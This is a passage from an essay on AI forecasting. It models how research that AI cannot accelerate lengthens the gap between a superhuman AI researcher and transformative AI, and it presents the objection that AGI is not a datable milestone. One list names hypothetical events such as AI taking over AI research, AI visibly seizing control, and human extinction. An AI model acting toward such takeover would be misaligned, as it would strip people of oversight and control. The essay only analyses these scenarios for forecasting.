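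### How much work AI can't speed up

Much of the dispute comes down to how much of the research between SAR and TED-AI is of a kind that more AI researchers can't accelerate. A simple formula shows why this matters:

gap = W × [b + (1 − b) ÷ k]

W is the number of years the research would take without AI, b is the share of the research that AI can't speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes the rest. The next table uses invented numbers, with W set to 10 years and k to 20.

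| Share that AI can't speed up | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 10% | About 1.5 years |
| 25% | Just under 3 years |
| 50% | A little over 5 years |
| All | 10 years |

A modest obstacle is enough to produce a gap of years. If AI can't speed up a quarter of the ten years of work, the gap would be at least two and a half years, even with infinitely fast AI researchers. Someone who expects a gap of a few months has to believe that AI can speed up almost all of the work, or that there is much less than ten years of it.

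Tadepalli gives a reason to think that k may be smaller than the 12-fold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff suggests. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest models rather than GPT-5.2, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. This underestimates AI's whole contribution, because the researchers were comparing the newest models with an older one, not with having no AI. Neither figure measures the speed-up from a SAR, which would be much better than the models that staff were using.

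People who expect a short gap can reply that b isn't fixed. AI researchers could look for methods that learn from less data or need fewer experiments, which would turn slow work into fast work. Cotra's forecast depends on this kind of argument. Erdil answers that computing power and data have to grow along with research effort. He thinks AI researchers in one data centre can't produce that growth by themselves, and that it requires an economy AI has already transformed.

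Two common arguments for a long gap, slow robot development and slow adoption by companies, don't apply to this one. TED-AI covers only cognitive work, so physical obstacles matter only if AI needs laboratories or other real-world experience to learn cognitive skills. Its test is also about what a system could do, regardless of whether companies adopt it. These delays do affect later milestones. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% was 2055 to 2060, which is 10 to 15 years after his date for remote work.

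### Six events that a timeline can refer to

Because capability and its effects can be years apart, a reader also needs to know what kind of event a timeline is about. Mowshowitz lists six:

1. An AI system with particular capabilities exists.
2. AI has some impact in the physical world.
3. The world passes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
4. AI has taken over AI research and people are effectively out of the loop.
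5. AI has visibly taken control.
6. Everyone is dead.

All the converted dates are for the first event. The third event matters more for plans to prevent a catastrophe. It could come before TED-AI if people hand over control to weaker systems, or long after it if they keep strong AI contained. A plan could therefore have a good forecast for TED-AI and still be wrong about how much time is left to act.

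Mowshowitz accepts that AI won't begin to improve itself at one exact moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point by which the process has clearly begun.

### The objection that there is no event to date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a threshold more thoroughly. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as being that AGI is not a clear threshold or one that anyone could act on, and that AI's important effects will depend on its long-term spread through society.

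They sort definitions of AGI into three types and find a serious flaw in each:

- Definitions based on impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the world as well as the AI. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.
- Definitions based on internal workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are very hard to test from outside.
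- Definitions based on behaviour usually come down to benchmarks, and developers can build systems that do well on benchmarks without being useful.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects will take decades even if the technology advances quickly. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread slowly, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. A declaration that AGI had arrived would therefore be of little help to a business or government deciding what to do next.

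This is a good objection to a table with a single column labelled "AGI", and part of it applies to TED-AI. Nobody is likely to run the AI Futures Project's full test for TED-AI, so people would have to judge from weaker evidence and could disagree for years. The test's threshold of 95% of remote jobs at least avoids arguments about the last few jobs, which employers or laws might reserve for people however capable AI becomes.

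The objection is much weaker against SAR, because that test concerns one company's choice and doesn't require AI to spread through the economy. Employees can already answer questions of this kind, as OpenAI's researchers did when they said how much of their team's staff they would trade for better models. Whether a company has a SAR might be uncertain for some months, but finding out wouldn't take decades.

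Narayanan and Kapoor see a need for early warning of AI that improves itself without limit. They think such self-improvement is unlikely, because collecting data and interacting with the real world take time, but they accept that they could be wrong. They also point out that either AGI or such self-improvement could arrive long before the other, which is a reason to date automated research separately from AGI, as the AI Futures Project does.

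Their argument also affects how to judge the forecasts later. Suppose AI beats top experts in most fields by October 2029 but fails at some ordinary office work until 2032. Hassabis and Legg could then both claim to have been right, even though their dates do not overlap.
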